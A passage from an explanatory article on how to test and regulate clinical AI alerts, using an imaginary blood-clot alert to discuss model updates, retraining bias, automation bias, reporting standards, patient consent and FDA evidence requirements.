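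Fosset and colleagues would let developers make small corrections during a trial, within limits set beforehand, but not rebuild the model. They describe a sepsis model whose estimates become unreliable for patients aged 70 or over. The hospital switches off alerts for that age group, and engineers recalibrate the model and run it silently for seven days before it goes live.

Seven days of silent running may be enough for a sepsis alert in a large hospital system, since the three hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied had about 95 cases a week. The imaginary hospitals have only about 8 clots a week among patients without prophylaxis, so a week could reveal a broken data feed or a surge in alerts, but not a loss of accuracy.

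Updates also make the result harder to interpret. If the first version raises prescribing by 4 percentage points among 70% of the patients, and the second raises it by 8 points among the rest, the average effect in the trial will be 5.2 points, which is not the effect of either version. One solution is an adaptive platform trial, in which researchers can add a new version as an extra group and drop an old one. Each version then needs controls from the same months, because comparing it with earlier patients would have the same weakness as a before-and-after study.

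Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, go further and propose testing the model, users, screens and updates together as a single intervention that keeps changing. Their proposal is mainly meant for language models. Such a trial can show whether a hospital benefits from having such a system, but another hospital could not install the same one. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that continual learning may be too risky for some uses, such as surgical robots.

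Trials of AI alerts are slow mainly when they measure deaths or blood clots. A trial that measures prescribing could finish in a few months, and the Kenyan trial of GPT-4o enrolled nearly 10,000 patients between April and July 2025. For a clot-prediction model that is updated perhaps once a year, keeping the same version for a few months is a small drawback.

### Retraining on data the alert has changed

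A successful alert distorts the records that developers need to train the next version. At the middle threshold, 6.6% of flagged patients would have a clot without the alert. If the alert brought prophylaxis to another 60% of them, and the drugs prevented 30% of clots, the rate would fall to 5.4%. A model retrained on these records would put some of these patients below the threshold, and their doctors would no longer receive the alert, even though it had lowered the patients' risk.

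The opposite bias can also occur, making the model seem more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues point out that researchers identify sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, more of the flagged patients will meet the definition. Wong's team found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model went live, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely. A clot alert could have a similar effect if it led doctors to order more scans and find small clots they would otherwise have missed.

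Developers can retrain the model on records from the control wards, where the alert did not directly influence care. After the trial, the hospitals could continue to withhold the alert from a small random share of patients to keep collecting unaffected data, but this is hard to justify if the alert has been shown to help.

### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice because a computer gave it. With a clot alert, a doctor might follow the alert and order heparin for a patient whose recent bleed is missing from the record, or might skip prophylaxis for a patient at obvious risk because no alert appeared. The alert log does not show the second error.

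If the software also scores patients in the control group, without showing doctors the results, the trial can measure how often alerts lead doctors to follow bad advice or to miss patients the software missed. Independent doctors who don't know which group each patient was in review a sample of records. They identify patients for whom the software wrongly recommended heparin and patients who needed prophylaxis but triggered no alert. If the alert wards gave heparin to more of the former than the control wards did, or prophylaxis to fewer of the latter, their doctors were relying on the software too much.

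Bad advice may be too rare for the trial to measure its effect on doctors precisely. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial rated 4% of red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The same share of 1,060 clot alerts would be about 42, or 21 in each group. Researchers could add an experiment that randomly shows doctors correct advice, wrong advice or no advice about invented patients. This would put nobody at risk, but doctors who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

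### What the reporting standards require

Three checklists cover successive stages of this work. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small early studies. According to Fosset and colleagues, it mainly requires researchers to describe how the tool fits into clinical work, how clinicians interact with it and what the developers changed during the study. SPIRIT-AI (2020) is for trial protocols, which must specify the model's version, how it may be updated, how people will oversee it and how the trial will handle data. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, sets out CONSORT-AI, which is for the finished report.

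Under CONSORT-AI, the report on the clot alert would have to state the model's version, what data it needs and what happened when data were missing. It would also have to explain what skills users needed, how the alert contributed to decisions and whether other people can obtain the software. It would have to analyse the model's errors or justify not doing so.

The general guidelines behind these checklists changed in 2025. They now include a section on open science and put more emphasis on harms (Moher, Boutron and colleagues, *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*). The AI checklist for trial reports has not been updated to match, so Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had to use the 2020 version in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. They want an extension for generative AI that would cover matters such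 as the standing instructions given to a language model.

Ko and colleagues examined 74 reports of generative AI trials. Only 23% fully described the version of the AI, 36.5% fully described errors, and none fully explained how the trial handled poor-quality input. A report had to satisfy every part of a checklist item to get credit for it. Ko and colleagues cite an earlier review of 65 AI trials in which the median report met 90% of the checklist, so the poor results may partly reflect the strict scoring and partly the difficulty of applying the items to chatbots.

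### Rapid trials inside a health system

Once hospitals can randomise alerts in their own software, they can keep testing. NYU Langone Health in New York does this routinely. According to *Learning health systems in primary care*, it evaluated ten existing practices in one year, including prompts for flu vaccines, mailed reminders and telephone scripts.

A disappointing trial result can still help a team improve an alert. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* reports that new wording for a flu-vaccine alert made almost no difference to how often it appeared. The team then removed the alert's dismiss button and stopped it from appearing in areas where staff carry out procedures. Alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, without a drop in vaccine orders. The imaginary hospitals could test two versions of their clot message in the same way. They would need about 7 weeks to detect a 10-point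 difference in prescribing.

Other health systems have found it harder to test so many ideas. *Building to learn* describes RapidEval, a trial unit that received 51 applications between December 2021 and February 2023. It selected eight and had carried out five of them. Rapid trials are also better suited to testing wording than to studying rare harms.

### Should patients have to consent?

Rapid trials usually depend on not asking each patient for consent. American rules allow an ethics board to waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk and would otherwise be impracticable. Supporters of a waiver can argue that a hospital may switch on an alert for everybody without asking, so it seems odd to require consent only when the hospital wants to test whether the alert works. Asking could also distort the trial, because patients who agree may differ from those who don't,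 and the conversation may remind the doctor about the condition the alert targets, such as blood clots. In a trial that randomises wards, a patient who refuses still has a doctor who sees the alerts.

The main objection to running a trial without consent is that nobody can be sure beforehand that the risk is minimal. The kidney-alert investigators assumed it was before they saw the deaths at two of their hospitals. Patients may also object to being in an experiment without knowing it, even a harmless one. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* rated 62 of 114 AI trials as low-risk, 49 as medium-risk and 3 as high-risk. All 114 had consent documents, so these figures are weak evidence about trials that went ahead without consent.

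Some health systems classify rapid tests as quality improvement, which faces fewer regulatory hurdles. *Learning health system strategies in the AI era* describes a group at UC San Diego Health that includes ethics board members and speeds up both research and quality improvement. Classifying a test as quality improvement does not change the risk to patients. For the clot alert, a waiver of consent is reasonable when the trial compares two wordings. Comparing the alert with no alert calls for more protection, because the alert may lead doctors to give more patients a drug that can cause bleeding. Notices on the wards, a way to opt out and independent monitoring would provide some of that protection.

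### What regulators ask for

An AI product can reach the market with much less evidence than such a trial would provide. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
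| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The true number of trials is probably higher, because the researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, and companies may have run others. However, the researchers classed 4 of the 34 linked studies as retrospective. The list is also a poor guide to alerts, since 78% of the devices are for radiology. Still, undercounting probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 1,357 and 3.

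Most of these devices took the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company does not have to run a prospective trial, and the older product may not have had one either. For updates, the FDA accepts a Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which the developer specifies in advance what may change. According to Fosset and colleagues, the FDA also expects monitoring after a product goes on sale, and the European Union's AI Act similarly emphasises documented changes and continuing oversight for high-risk health AI. These measures can show that a model has become less accurate, but not whether patients are better off with it.

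Abulibdeh and colleagues want stricter requirements. A developer would first test its device on varied past data, then run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation, and later run a trial of at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes that matter to them. They cite the original Epic sepsis model, which hospitals adopted widely before an independent study found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients.

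A trial of 2,000 patients would be of little use for testing the clot alert. If 3% of the control group had a clot, the rate in the alert group would have to fall to about 1.2% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That reduction is twice what the drugs would achieve even if the alert persuaded doctors to treat everybody. Trials of this size would miss the benefit of many useful alerts and detect it in a few only by luck.

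Opponents of mandatory trials can also argue that trials are expensive, that software is updated quickly, and that results from one hospital may not hold at another because hospitals differ. Fosset and colleagues would require only monitoring for low-risk, well-validated tools and reserve trials for new or high-risk ones. But monitoring has no control group, so it can't show whether the software caused an improvement. In several of the trials described earlier, care improved just as much without the software.

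Cost is a weaker argument against requiring trials for alerts than for most medical products, because the software can randomise patients or wards and collect most of the data itself. Regulators or hospital groups could reasonably require that an alert be introduced through a randomised trial that measures prescribing, bleeding and delays, at least when the alert promotes a treatment that can do harm. Requiring proof that every alert prevents clots or deaths would in practice ban most alerts, including some that work.
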